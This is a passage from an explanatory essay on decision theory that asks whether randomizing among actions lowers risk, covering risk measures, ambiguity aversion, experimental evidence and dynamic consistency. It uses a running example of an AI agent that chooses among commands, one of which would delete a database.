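- the expected loss plus a multiple of the variance or of its square root, the standard deviation
- the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare average gains with their standard deviation.

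Cheng and Jaimungal remark that the entropic measure promotes randomized actions and suggest it for a trader who wants to be hard to predict. But they derive an inequality in which a mixture's entropic risk is at least the average of its parts' risks, which gives the trader no reason to randomize.

Delage and colleagues also identify four kinds of measure that can favour a mixture, all of which are based on how results differ from the policy's own mean. Mean semi-variance is the expected loss plus the average squared shortfall below the mean, counting results above the mean as zero. Mean semi-deviation uses the square root of that average instead. Measures that replace the square in the variance with another power, such as the fourth, can also favour mixtures.

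Unlike variance, semi-variance can't be written as a minimum over t, because setting t below the worst possible result would make the shortfall zero. The shortfall has to be measured from the mean. Mixing a policy with one that has a lower mean lowers the overall mean, so the first policy's bad results fall short of it by less. If the shortfall is measured from a fixed target instead, mixing can't lower the target, and Delage and colleagues confirm that the measure then never favours a mixture.

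For Safe, Gamble and their even mixture, with k = 0.01 in the entropic measure, the risks are:

| Risk measure | Safe | Gamble | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | −5 | −8.99 | −6.995 |
| Value-at-risk, 1% | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | −5 | 91 | 45.25 |
| Entropic | −5 | 313 | 248 |
| Worst possible loss | −5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Mean semi-variance | −5 | 1,009 | 502 |

Even mean semi-variance does not favour this mixture. A loss of 1,000 is so far below the mean of either policy that lowering the mean by 2 hardly matters. Measures that can favour mixtures may not do so when only one of the policies has a rare catastrophe.

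Value-at-risk does badly in the table for a different reason. Gamble's disaster has a probability below 1%, so the measure excludes it and rates Gamble as safer than Safe. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) also points out that value-at-risk, unlike CVaR, is not concave in the probabilities, so a mixture can have a lower value-at-risk than the average of its parts. Suppose one policy loses 1,000 with probability 1.5% and otherwise loses nothing, which gives it a value-at-risk of 1,000 at the 1% level. Another policy never loses anything, so its value-at-risk is 0. An even mixture of the two has a 0.75% probability of the loss, and its value-at-risk is also 0. The theorem still holds, because the mixture is no safer than the harmless policy, but an agent could satisfy a cap on value-at-risk by randomizing while still following the dangerous policy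 half the time.

### Choosing a project with a die

To illustrate the gain from randomizing, Delage and colleagues consider a manager who must carry out one of five projects. Each project has two equally likely values, one low and one high, in millions of dollars. The manager minimizes mean semi-variance.

| Project | Low | High | Mean | Mean semi-variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.52 | −0.52 |
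| 2 | 0.04 | 1.79 | 0.92 | −0.53 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 3.50 | 1.73 | −0.15 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 5.39 | 2.65 | 1.13 |
| 5 | −0.51 | 6.62 | 3.06 | 3.30 |

Project 2 is the best single choice, with a mean semi-variance of −0.53 (lower is better). Tossing a coin between projects 1 and 3 gives −0.57, although each is worse than project 2 on its own. The best policy chooses project 1 with probability 81% and project 4 with 19%, which gives −0.69.

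The best mixture includes project 4, even though it is the second-riskiest of the five, because mixing reduces its shortfall below the mean. On its own, project 4's low value of −0.10 is 2.75 below its mean. The mixture's mean is about 0.92, so the same value is only 1.02 below it, and the squared shortfall drops from about 7.5 to 1.05. Project 1's results are now below the mean as well, but not by much. The two projects' semi-variances average about 0.72 when weighted by their probabilities in the mixture, while the mixture's semi-variance is about 0.24.

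The mixture probably doesn't make the manager any safer. It has almost the same mean as project 2, but it loses money about one time in ten, whereas project 2 never does. Over the worst 5% of cases, the mixture loses 0.10 on average and project 2 gains 0.04, so CVaR favours project 2. In return, the mixture offers a small chance of gaining 5.39.

The gain also disappears once the manager has rolled the die. If the roll selects project 1, the manager faces a risk of −0.52, and if it selects project 4, the risk is 1.13. Project 2 is still available at −0.53 and is better than either, so the manager now has a reason to ignore the die. (How to respond depends on whether one should judge a policy before or after the draw.)

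Another defect makes mean semi-variance a weak argument for randomizing. Suppose one policy yields 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second yields 0 or 10. If the same coin flip decides both outcomes, the second policy never does worse than the first. Yet its mean semi-variance, where lower is better, is 7.5, against −0.375 for the first. The larger prize raises the mean, so the zero falls further below it and is penalized more.

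Some coherent measures can also favour mixtures, so this defect is not the whole explanation. Mean semi-deviation is coherent if the weight on the shortfall is at most 1. Delage and colleagues apply it, with a weight of 1, to a policy that yields √2 or −√2 with equal probability and another that yields −0.22 with probability 2/3 and −1.31 with probability 1/3. The policies have risks of 1 and about 1.003. An even mixture has a risk of 0.990, only about 1% lower than that of the less risky policy. (Their working paper gives 1.029 for the second policy, apparently by mistake.)

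### Two cautious criteria at once

Cheng and Jaimungal give an example with a larger gain, again under a coherent measure. Option A gives a loss of 5 with probability 0.1 and no loss otherwise. Option B gives a loss of 1.4 with probability 0.5 and no loss otherwise. The risk is the larger of (1) 0.8 times the expected loss plus 0.2 times the CVaR over the worst 10% of cases and (2) the CVaR over the worst 50%.

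| | Option A | Option B | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 × expected loss + 0.2 × CVaR (worst 10%) | 1.4 | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| CVaR (worst 50%) | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Risk (the larger score) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Each score of the even mixture is the average of the scores of A and B, so randomizing can't beat the better option on either score alone. The mixture has lower risk because the risk is the larger of the two scores. A does badly on one score and B on the other, while the mixture does moderately well on both. Drawing B with probability 5/12 instead of 1/2 lowers the risk slightly further, to about 1.17.

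Someone might use such a measure out of uncertainty about which kind of caution is appropriate. Cheng and Jaimungal compare the situation to a game against an adversary who knows the probabilities of the agent's actions and picks the score that looks worse, but has to pick before seeing which action the agent draws. The guard with two sites to protect gained from randomizing for the same reason. (Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves can have a similar effect.)

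Unlike the guard, the agent may have no real adversary. The best choice is B if the first score is right and A if the second is. The mixture is best under neither score and is attractive only as a compromise. Like the manager's die, it also loses its advantage after the draw, when the agent is left with an option whose risk is 1.4.

Delage and colleagues identify a property that rules out such cases, which is additivity for comonotone payoffs. Two payoffs are comonotone if they rise and fall together, so neither can hedge the other. Additivity means that the risk of their sum equals the sum of their risks. If a convex, law-invariant measure has this property, is monotone, and falls by exactly the amount of any sure gain, it is a spectral measure and never favours a mixture. CVaR meets these conditions. Mean semi-deviation does not, and the larger of two spectral measures may not.

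### Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility

In philosophy, the best-known defence of a risk-averse alternative to expected utility is Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. Her rule starts from the worst result and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that improvement. For a policy with two results, of which the better has probability p, this gives

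value = worst + r(p)·(best − worst).

If r(p) = p, the value is ordinary expected utility. A risk-averse agent has a convex r, such as r(p) = p², which gives uncertain improvements less weight than their probability.

Suppose that the payoffs in the running example are also the utilities. With r(p) = p², Gamble is worth −1,000 + 0.999² × 1,010, or about 7.98, still more than Safe's 5. Gamble falls just below Safe only with a function as steep as r(p) = p⁵, which makes it worth 4.96. An agent with that function is close to indifferent between the two policies, yet the even mixture is worth only about 2.65 to it, much less than either policy.

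The mixture scores poorly because r is convex. This rule belongs to the rank-dependent utility family, which Wang and Wu study. The probability that a mixture yields more than any given amount is the average of the probabilities for its parts. Because r is convex, applying it to that average gives at most the average of the weights r gives the parts. Adding up over all amounts, the mixture's value is at most the average of its parts' values, so it can never be better than both.

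Wang and Wu also prove a converse. If r is continuous but not convex, and payoffs serve as utilities, the rule ranks some mixture of policies above every policy in the mixture. In Buchak's theory, the shape of r is up to the agent, so the theory rules out a reason to randomize only for agents who are risk-averse in her sense at every probability.

An agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent to mixing two equally good policies. An agent that departs from expected utility can like or dislike such mixtures, and a convex r makes it dislike them. Giving up expected utility is therefore not enough to make an agent prefer randomizing.

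### Do people choose to randomize?

Agranov and Ortoleva ran an experiment in 2017 to test whether people randomize on purpose when they know the odds. According to Lucia's *An Experimental and Theoretical Investigation of Decision-Making Under Risk* (2024), they asked participants to choose between the same two lotteries several times in a row, and also let them hand a choice over to an external randomizing device. Someone who clearly prefers one lottery has no reason to change answers or give up the choice. Delage and colleagues cite the experiment among the evidence that people do randomize deliberately.

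These methods can detect a liking for randomizing but not a dislike of it, because a participant who gives the same answer every time may prefer one lottery or may dislike mixing the two. Lucia, in work with Shunto Kobayashi, ran an online experiment with 500 people that can detect either attitude.

Suppose one option pays $15 for certain and the other is a lottery that pays $30 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing. An even mixture of them pays $30 with probability 0.35, $15 with probability 0.5 and nothing with probability 0.15. Participants chose between the sure $15 and the mixture in one question, and between the lottery and the mixture in another. Someone who follows expected utility and strictly prefers one option will choose the mixture exactly once, when the alternative is the option they like less. Choosing the mixture both times suggests that they like randomizing, and rejecting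 it both times suggests that they dislike it. Each participant answered 25 such pairs of questions with different prizes and probabilities, and had a one-in-six chance of a bonus based on one of their choices.

More than 47% of the pairs of answers conflicted with expected utility. In about 55% of these, the participant chose the mixture both times. So participants favoured mixing in roughly 26% of all pairs and avoided it in roughly 21%.

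Random answers would produce 25% of each, so these totals alone are weak evidence of a real preference. Pure carelessness is unlikely, though, because only three participants failed both questions in which one lottery was plainly better than the other, and the answers varied systematically with the lotteries. In sets of lotteries where a liking for mixtures made up more of the conflicting answers, so did the common ratio effect, which is the tendency to choose a sure prize over a risky one but to switch when the chances of both shrink by the same factor. The correlation across the 25 sets was 0.63, whereas cumulative prospect theory, a leading descriptive model that also weights probabilities by a function, predicted a negative correlation.

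Even a robust liking for mixtures would show only that some people's preferences do not fit expected utility or a convex version of Buchak's rule, not that randomizing is a good way to choose. These theories may be too narrow, or the people may be making a mistake. The wider evidence does not settle which, since Delage and colleagues also list experiments in which randomizing was attributed to error and others in which people disliked it. One possible motive they mention for randomizing is to avoid regret over a difficult decision. This may be a good reason for a person to toss a coin, but it has no obvious counterpart in a designer's choice of policy for an AI agent.

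People may also mix because they are unsure of their own preferences. In a separate experiment, Lucia found that people were more likely to choose in line with expected utility when they answered quickly and reported high confidence. If people often mix because they can't decide, their choices are poor evidence that the mixture is less risky. The largest prize in the experiment on mixing was also only $30 and the worst result was to win nothing, so participants never had to weigh a small probability of severe harm.

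## Does randomizing help when the probabilities are unknown?

Randomizing can help an agent that judges each policy by the least favourable probabilities it considers possible. The risk measures discussed so far all start from known probabilities. Someone who installs an AI agent on an unfamiliar system may not know the probabilities, or even which of two commands is the dangerous one. Economists call this uncertainty about probabilities "ambiguity".

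A common way to evaluate policies when the probabilities are unknown is the worst-case rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler derived from axioms in 1989. The evaluator calculates each policy's expected value under every set of probabilities consistent with the evidence, scores the policy by the lowest of these values, and picks the policy with the highest score.

### Two commands and a coin

Suppose the agent must run one of two commands. One is harmless and worth 10, the other deletes the database and is worth −1,000, and nobody has any evidence about which is which. Write q for the probability that the first command is the one that deletes. Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, always running the first command has a worst-case probability of catastrophe of 1, and so does always running the second. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, the probability is

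0.5·q + 0.5·(1 − q) = 0.5,

whatever q is. The worst-case expected value rises from −1,000 to −495.

Someone who assigns equal odds to the two possibilities gains nothing by tossing the coin, because the toss and both fixed choices are then each worth −495. The benefit therefore comes from the worst-case criterion. The two evaluators have the same evidence and agree about what the coin does, and they disagree only about whether to assume even odds or the worst odds.

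A little evidence can make the coin toss useless under the worst-case rule too. If q lies between 0.6 and 0.9, running the second command causes a catastrophe with probability at most 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the coin toss. The coin toss helps only if the evidence leaves open which command is more likely to be the harmful one.

Randomizing also helps only because one of the two commands is certain to be harmless. If both might delete the database, then in the worst case both do, and the probability of catastrophe under the coin toss is 1 again. Randomizing lowers the worst-case probability only when the options can't all be catastrophic together, so an agent that knows nothing about its options gains nothing from it.

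Some other criteria for ambiguity also reward randomizing. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, discusses minimax regret, which measures how far a policy falls short of the best action in each possible state of the world and favors the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Either command alone can fall short by 1,010, but the coin toss always falls short by 505. Manski explains that randomizing helps because it allows an action to be taken with any probability from 0 to 1, rather than only 0 or 1.

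If the agent can also follow Safe, which is worth 5 for certain, Safe is a better choice than the coin toss under equal odds, the worst-case rule and minimax regret.

### An urn with many colours

The comparison with Safe changes when there are more options but still only one bad one. Delage and colleagues describe an urn that holds balls of K colours in unknown proportions. A player names a colour and draws a ball, losing $1 if the ball has that colour and winning $1 otherwise. Every ball might have the named colour, so the worst case is a certain loss. If the player picks the colour by rolling a fair K-sided die, the probability of losing is exactly 1/K, whatever the urn contains. On average, the player then breaks even with two colours and gains $0.98 with a hundred.

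The 1,000 look-alike commands from the discussion of expected value, exactly one of which deletes everything, have the same structure.

| Policy | Value under equal odds | Value under the worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always run the seventeenth command | 8.99 | −1,000 |
| Draw a command at random | 8.99 | 8.99 |
| Safe | 5 | 5 |

The random draw has the same outcome distribution as Sampler, so Sampler now has a defence that expected value could not give it. A worst-case evaluator who can't identify the bad command will reject every fixed choice among the 1,000, accept Safe, and like the random draw better still. The draw is worth 10 − 1,010/K with K commands, which is more than 5 if there are more than 202 of them. (Quantilizers, which draw from the best-scoring part of a trusted distribution of actions, use a similar idea against costs that nobody can specify.)

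The defence depends heavily on the assumption that exactly one command would delete the database. If as many as ten of the 1,000 commands might delete it, the worst-case value of the draw falls to −0.1, and Safe is better.

### A theorem about ambiguity-averse measures

With known probabilities, many risk measures never favour a mixture. Delage and colleagues prove that under ambiguity nearly all of them do, in at least one decision problem. Their theorem covers any risk measure that meets the following conditions:

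- Better results never raise the risk, and any sure gain lowers it by that amount, as with coherent measures.
- A policy is never riskier than another if its possible outcome distributions are all possible under the other one too. So narrowing down the probabilities never raises the risk.
- A policy that is no riskier than another under each possible set of probabilities is no riskier overall.
- The risk changes gradually as the outcome distribution changes, which mathematicians call the Lebesgue property.

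The first three conditions imply that the measure must equal the risk under the least favourable probabilities, so they justify the worst-case rule for anyone who accepts them. The theorem also assumes that the world contains one quantity with a known, evenly spread distribution and another about which nothing is known.

The proof adds colours to the urn until rolling the die is better than naming any one colour. The number of colours needed depends on the risk measure. One example is CVaR over the worst 1% of cases, under which a mixture is never better than its best component when the probabilities are known. A fixed command has a worst-case CVaR of 1,000. With 100 commands, drawing one at random does no better, because disasters fill the entire worst 1%. With 1,000 commands, the draw's CVaR is 91, the same as Gamble's. The measure that scores a policy by its worst possible loss is an exception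 to the theorem, because it does not change gradually. Under that measure, the draw's risk is 1,000 however many commands there are.

The theorem guarantees only that randomizing helps in some problem, not in every problem. Delage and colleagues show that it doesn't help, with or without ambiguity, if the agent can blend its options freely and the measure is convex. They still suggest that ambiguity-averse planners who consider only deterministic plans may be taking avoidable risks, and they list hospital admissions, delivery routes and the siting of facilities among the problems where randomizing might help.

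### Five projects with uncertain odds

For a less extreme case, Delage and colleagues return to the manager who must choose one of five projects. The probability that a project takes its low value is now known only to be roughly 0.5, and the possible error grows with the project's mean. The probability could be as high as 0.66 for project 1, 0.77 for project 2, and 1 for the other three. But the errors are jointly limited, so if one project's probability is at its maximum, the probability for every other project is exactly 0.5.

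| Choice | Expected value at even odds | Worst-case expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Project 2 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Project 3 | 1.73 | −0.05 |
| Project 4 | 2.65 | −0.10 |
| Project 5 | 3.06 | −0.51 |
| Best mixture | 2.31 | 1.48 |

The best single project has a worst-case value of 0.50 million dollars, and the best mixture has 1.48 million. (The working paper attributes the 0.50 to project 5, apparently by mistake, since its own formula gives that figure for project 1.)

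The mixture draws project 3 with probability 47%, project 4 with 30% and project 5 with 23%. These are the three worst projects to commit to, but only one of them can be fully at its worst. The probabilities keep the damage at about 0.83 whichever one it is. If all the projects could be at their worst together, the mixture's worst-case value would be the average of its projects' worst-case values, and project 1 would be the best choice again. However, if the odds turn out to be even, the manager gives up about 0.75 by using the mixture instead of choosing project 5.

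Equal probabilities are best only when the options are interchangeable. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for finding a nearly optimal mixture in general. The method starts with equal weights on all the policies, finds the state of the world that is worst for that mixture, and shrinks the weight of each policy according to its loss in that state. It repeats these steps and then averages all the mixtures it has tried. With five policies and losses between 0 and 1, 1,288 rounds are enough to guarantee a worst-case loss within 0.05 of the best achievable. The researchers used the method to choose where to run a policy experiment, and found that picking the site uniformly at random was usually not optimal. In some cases, almost all the probability went to the most representative site.

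### Why the order of the draw matters

So far, the unknown probabilities have not depended on the result of the coin flip. If something unfavourable can happen in response to the result, randomizing no longer protects against them. Economists have argued for decades about whether the protection also disappears when the flip happens before the uncertain event without affecting it.

The argument began with a thought experiment Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. People win a prize if they guess the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. They typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the urn with known proportions. This preference is called ambiguity aversion. Raiffa replied in the same year that anyone can toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on.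 The chance of winning is then one half whatever the proportions are, so nobody needs to avoid the unknown urn.

Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, lay out a bet of this kind as a table of payoffs:

| | Ball is red | Ball is black |
|---|---|---|
| Coin shows heads | $10 | $0 |
| Coin shows tails | $0 | $10 |

Reading down the columns supports Raiffa, because the coin gives an even chance of $10 whatever the ball's colour. Reading along the rows suggests instead that the coin has only replaced one ambiguous bet with another. After heads, the bet pays only if the ball is red, and after tails, only if it is black, and the probability of each colour is unknown.

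The two readings correspond to two ways of applying the worst-case rule. If the mixture follows policy X with probability θ and policy Y otherwise, its value is either

min over q of [θ·V(X, q) + (1 − θ)·V(Y, q)]

or

θ·[min over q of V(X, q)] + (1 − θ)·[min over q of V(Y, q)].

The first formula uses one set of unfavourable probabilities for the whole mixture, while the second uses a separate set for each result of the draw. With the two commands, the coin toss has a catastrophe probability of 0.5 under the first formula and 1 under the second, which is no better than either command alone.

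Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, objects to Raiffa that people still face the ambiguity after tossing the coin, which is in line with the second formula. His model takes a weighted average of the two formulas, with weight δ on the first. Someone with δ = 1 fully accepts Raiffa's argument, someone with δ = 0 sees no use in the coin, and someone with a negative δ dislikes it. When a catastrophe is possible, a δ even slightly below 1 can change the choice. Drawing from the 1,000 commands is worth 8.99 by the first formula and −1,000 by the second, so it beats Safe only if δ is above about 0.996.

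For a designer choosing a policy in advance, the second formula often seems too pessimistic. It assumes that the first command is the bad one if the coin shows heads and that the second is the bad one if it shows tails. No single state of the world fits both assumptions. Making both is reasonable if an attacker can see the draw and then tamper with the chosen command, as when the guard's position leaks. But if one of the commands has been faulty since last month, a coin toss today can't move the fault to the other. Monet and Vergopoulos consider the two orders equally plausible in general and say that the right one depends on the application. In an application, though, whether the harmful fact can depend on the draw probably matters more than which event comes first.

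The second formula does describe the agent's position after the draw. Whichever of the 1,000 commands it has drawn, the worst-case value of running it is −1,000, and an agent that applies the worst-case rule again will prefer Safe. It can benefit from randomizing only if it is committed to obeying the draw. Delage and colleagues report a similar distinction in 2016 work by Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey. In that framework, people may gain by committing to follow a draw before seeing it, but not by deciding after seeing it.

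### When the draw protects only in part

Unknown probabilities may be settled partly before the random draw and partly after it. *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) models a case in which nature chooses a set of possible probabilities before the person acts and one member of that set afterwards. In this model, randomizing removes only the ambiguity about which set was chosen.

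Suppose that which of the two commands is more likely to delete the database is already fixed but unknown, while the exact probability is still open. Then q is between 0.5 and 1 in one scenario and between 0 and 0.5 in the other. Choosing one command without randomizing still has a worst-case catastrophe probability of 1. With a coin toss in the first scenario, the first command's probability of deleting the database could be as high as 1 and the second's as high as 0.5, which gives an average of 0.75. The second scenario gives the same figure. The coin toss therefore lowers the worst-case probability by 0.25, half as much as it would if the exact probability were also fixed.

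Akita and Nakamura (2025) go further in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, arguing that an early draw can make things worse. For example, someone who knows neither city might be offered a bet that pays $100 if the temperature in Athens is at least 20°C, and a similar bet on Beijing. If a coin decides between the bets, the person ends up with an ambiguous bet either way, and the payoff now depends on the weather in two unfamiliar places instead of one.

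In their model, people can narrow down the probabilities by thinking, but thinking has a cost. Suppose a person's worst-case probability of winning is 0.3 for either city, and $5 worth of thinking raises it to 0.45 for one city. Thinking about Athens and betting on it is then worth $45 − $5 = $40. With the coin, thinking about both cities is worth $45 − $10 = $35, thinking about only one is worth $32.50, and thinking about neither is worth $30. All three are worse than choosing one city and thinking only about that one.

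A company that inspects commands before an agent runs them has the same problem. If the agent always runs the seventeenth command, the company has to inspect only that one, but if the agent draws from 1,000 commands, the company has to inspect them all. The company may do better to spend its money on removing the ambiguity about one command than on a draw that spreads the ambiguity across all 1,000.

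### Do people who dislike ambiguity want the coin?

If Raiffa is right, ambiguity-averse people should value a coin that chooses their bet. Dominiak and Schnedler (2011), in *Attitudes toward uncertainty and randomization*, tested this with two urns, each holding 20 table tennis balls that were either yellow or white. The participants saw that one urn was half yellow and half white, but learned the contents of the other only after the experiment. A yellow or white ticket paid 100 units of experimental money if a ball of that colour was drawn. The toss of a coin supplied by one of the participants determined whether a "chameleon ticket" became a yellow or a white ticket for the unknown urn.

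Participants showed how much they valued each ticket by choosing 20 times between the ticket and a sure payment, which rose from 2.5 to 97.5 units. Dominiak and Schnedler paid out every decision, rather than one chosen at random as many experiments do, so that no other random device would interfere with the coin. They counted participants as liking randomization if they valued the chameleon ticket above both the yellow and the white ticket for the unknown urn.

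According to Saito's tabulation of the results, only 6 of 35 ambiguity-averse participants liked the coin, while 17 were neutral and 12 disliked it. Of the 14 ambiguity-neutral participants, 12 were neutral about the coin and 2 disliked it. The samples are small, but the results don't support the idea that ambiguity-averse people generally want to randomize. Saito reads them as evidence that δ varies from person to person. He also cites an experiment by Spears with similar results, and a field experiment by Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker that did find a preference for randomizing.

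The participants may have missed Raiffa's argument, but fuller explanation does not seem to persuade people to accept standard expected utility. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2024), clarifying the decision problem further moved participants towards the choices that models of ambiguity aversion predict.

Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022), in *Randomize at your own Risk*, found more sensitivity to randomization with a less direct test. Participants could bet on a bag known to hold one red and one blue chip, to win €10, or on a bag holding two chips of unknown colours, to win €10.20. Choosing the known bag meant giving up €0.20 of the prize to avoid ambiguity. In a control group of 84 people, who picked a colour and then made a single choice of bag, about half chose the known bag.

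Four other groups, of 87 to 89 people each, chose a bag for each colour, and a die roll determined which of their choices counted. Someone who picks the unknown bag both times then has a 50% chance of €10.20 whichever chip comes out, so the die serves the same purpose as Raiffa's coin. In these groups, only 25% to 29% consistently paid to avoid the unknown bag. Baillon and colleagues conclude that about half of the ambiguity-averse participants treated their choices as a single gamble hedged by the die, while the other half considered each choice separately. This conclusion rests on comparing different groups, and no participant had to state how much they valued the die.

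Rolling the die before or after drawing the chips made little difference. In a follow-up study, Baillon and colleagues filled the unknown bag only after rolling the die, which should have removed the protection according to the models of Saito and of Ke and Zhang. Even so, fewer participants avoided the unknown bag than when they made a single choice. If whoever filled the bag did not know how the die had landed, those who didn't avoid it had good reason, because the contents could not depend on the roll and the chance of winning was still one half.

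## Should a policy be judged before or after its action is drawn?

An agent can have reason to pick one of 1,000 look-alike commands at random, then have reason to ignore the result once it is drawn. The same is true of a manager who rolls a die to choose between projects. Usually, the judgment made before the draw should guide the choice, as long as it accounts for everything anyone can still do afterwards, such as blocking a bad command.

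### The designer chooses the policy

A company that deploys an AI agent chooses the probabilities of the agent's actions, not which action is drawn on a given occasion. If the company can act only before the draw, it chooses only an outcome distribution, and any law-invariant criterion must rate Gamble and Sampler alike. Delage and colleagues link law invariance to the reduction of compound lotteries, the principle that a two-stage gamble is exactly as good as a single gamble with the same overall probabilities.

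Someone who rejects this principle can end up choosing more disasters. An evaluator who never accepts a policy that might select an indefensible action will accept Gamble and reject Sampler. If the probability of Gamble's hidden fault doubles to 0.002, Gamble is still worth 7.98, more than Safe, and its one command is still a good bet, so she still chooses it over Sampler. Over 100,000 uses, about 100 more databases are lost than under Sampler, and the firms that lose their data don't benefit from the agent having acted defensibly every time.

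### In the bad branch

About once in 1,000 uses, Sampler has the agent run a command that is certain to delete everything. Once that command has been drawn, the low probability of drawing it does not justify running it, because the draw is over. Suppose a pharmacist fills one prescription in 1,000 with poison, choosing the patient at random. Her customers may be no more likely to die than those of a careful colleague whose supplier occasionally mislabels a bottle, but nobody would call the two equally good pharmacists.

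Part of the difference is that she could stop, and so could Sampler. An evaluator who judges before the draw can agree, since replacing any action the policy might draw with a better one raises the policy's expected value. If the agent is free to pick any action, a policy is therefore best before the draw exactly when every action it might draw is still best afterwards. Evaluators have reason to remove the deletion command whether they judge before or after the draw.

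Judging the policy before the draw and judging it after lead to different verdicts on Sampler only if nobody can remove its bad action. The company must then choose between Sampler as it is and Safe, and by expected value it should choose Sampler. Someone who sees the bad action drawn will object that the agent should do something else, which assumes that it still can. If it can, the company can plan for that in advance; otherwise, the objection comes too late to guide any choice.

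The conflict is harder to resolve under criteria other than expected utility, because the best plan can then include actions that fail the same criterion once the agent has drawn them.

### The mother and the second flip

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, describes a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Expected utility cannot represent this preference if only the final result matters, because the toss then has the same expected utility as giving the treat to either child.

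She tosses the coin and Benjamin loses. He reminds her that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and is now about to give Abigail the treat. He asks for a second flip. If she always agrees, the loser of each flip can make the same argument, and nobody ever gets the treat. If she refuses, she has to explain why the preference that justified the first flip does not justify another.

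The mother's problem is time consistency, which economists also call dynamic consistency. A plan is time-consistent if it was judged best at the start and is still judged best when the time comes to carry it out. New information can justify abandoning a plan, but the mother knew all along that one of the children would lose. Critics object that preferences like hers lead people to make plans and then abandon them for no good reason.

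Many people would apparently grant a second flip. For *When Fair Isn't Fair*, researchers looked at people who had given ten blue lottery tickets to one household in order to even out two households' chances of a prize. On learning that the winning ticket was blue, most preferred to divide the blue tickets equally between the households. *When Fair Isn't Fair* interprets the most common attitude as a consistent preference for applying a simple moral rule, not as a change of mind. (Whether a lottery is fairer to the people it affects is a separate question.)

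### Why the plan unravels

Raiffa made an earlier version of the charge in 1968, and Lotito sets it out step by step in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. If a person draws an orange ball, she gets a prize the organizer announced in advance. If she draws a white ball, she chooses between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. At 8.55 she says what she would choose after a white ball, at 9.00 she draws, and at 9.05, if the ball is white, she makes the choice.

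When the orange prize is $1 million, many people plan to take the sure million, which guarantees them $1 million whichever ball they draw. When the orange prize is nothing, many plan to gamble, because they then compare a 10% chance of $5 million with an 11% chance of $1 million. This pair of preferences is the Allais paradox, and it violates expected utility theory. At 9.05, the person has a white ball in her hand and can no longer win the orange prize, so she faces the same choice in both games. If she considers only what can still happen, she must choose the same option in both, which breaks one of her two plans.

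*Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2025) describes the general conflict. It uses "consequentialism" for the principle that a choice should depend only on what could still happen, which is narrower than the moral theory of that name. "Reduction" means that a plan is as good as the one-off option that yields the same results. Suppose someone prefers f to g if a certain event happens, and also if it doesn't, but prefers g to f before finding out. By reduction she plans to choose g, but once she finds out, consequentialism leads her to choose f whether or not the event happened. She therefore can't satisfy both principles and also time consistency, which requires her to follow her plan.

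Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, replies that time consistency should apply only to the contingencies a person envisages and plans for, not those a theorist selects. He argues that this restricted principle is compatible with both consequentialism and departures from expected utility. The restriction is unlikely to help when the draw is deliberate, since anyone who tosses a coin to decide has envisaged both results.

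### Judging again after the draw

One response is to accept that the draw changes the situation and to choose again afterwards. In the earlier example of 1,000 look-alike commands, a company using the worst-case rule values the random draw at 8.99 beforehand, the selected command at −1,000 afterwards, and Safe at 5 throughout. We also assume that setting up the draw reduces the company's payoff by 1.

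Lotito distinguishes three ways to choose in such situations. A myopic chooser does what looks best at each moment, without considering what it will do later. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and rules out any plan it would not carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it.

| Way of choosing | What the company does | Worst-case value at the start |
|---|---|---|
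| Myopic | Pays for the draw, rejects the result and follows Safe | 4 |
| Sophisticated | Follows Safe from the beginning | 5 |
| Resolute | Pays for the draw and runs the selected command | 7.99 |

The myopic company pays for a draw that it then ignores. The sophisticated company avoids this waste but gives up 2.99 by its own standard. The sophisticated company also has a reason to avoid information. If the draw were free and the software ran the selected command without displaying its number, the company could have 8.99. If the software displayed the number first, the company would switch to Safe and get 5. It should therefore pay up to 3.99 not to see the number, even though the number reveals nothing about whether the command is harmful. Bradley and Stefánsson do not consider this kind of aversion to information irrational. They think it follows naturally from wanting known chances, and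 that treating it as a fault begs the question.

Choosing afresh is easier to defend when the new information bears on which option is better. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or green in unknown proportions. A bet on "black or green" has a 2/3 chance of winning, while a bet on "red or green" has a chance between 1/3 and 1. A person who dislikes ambiguity picks "black or green". She then learns that the drawn ball is not green. Her bet now wins only if the ball is black, so its chance is between 0 and 2/3, while the bet she turned down has a chance between 1/3 and 1. She has good reason to switch, and Bradley and Stefánsson think sticking to the plan would mean ignoring what she has learned. They would give up reduction in this case, because a person who expects to learn something before choosing is not in the same position as one who must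 choose now.

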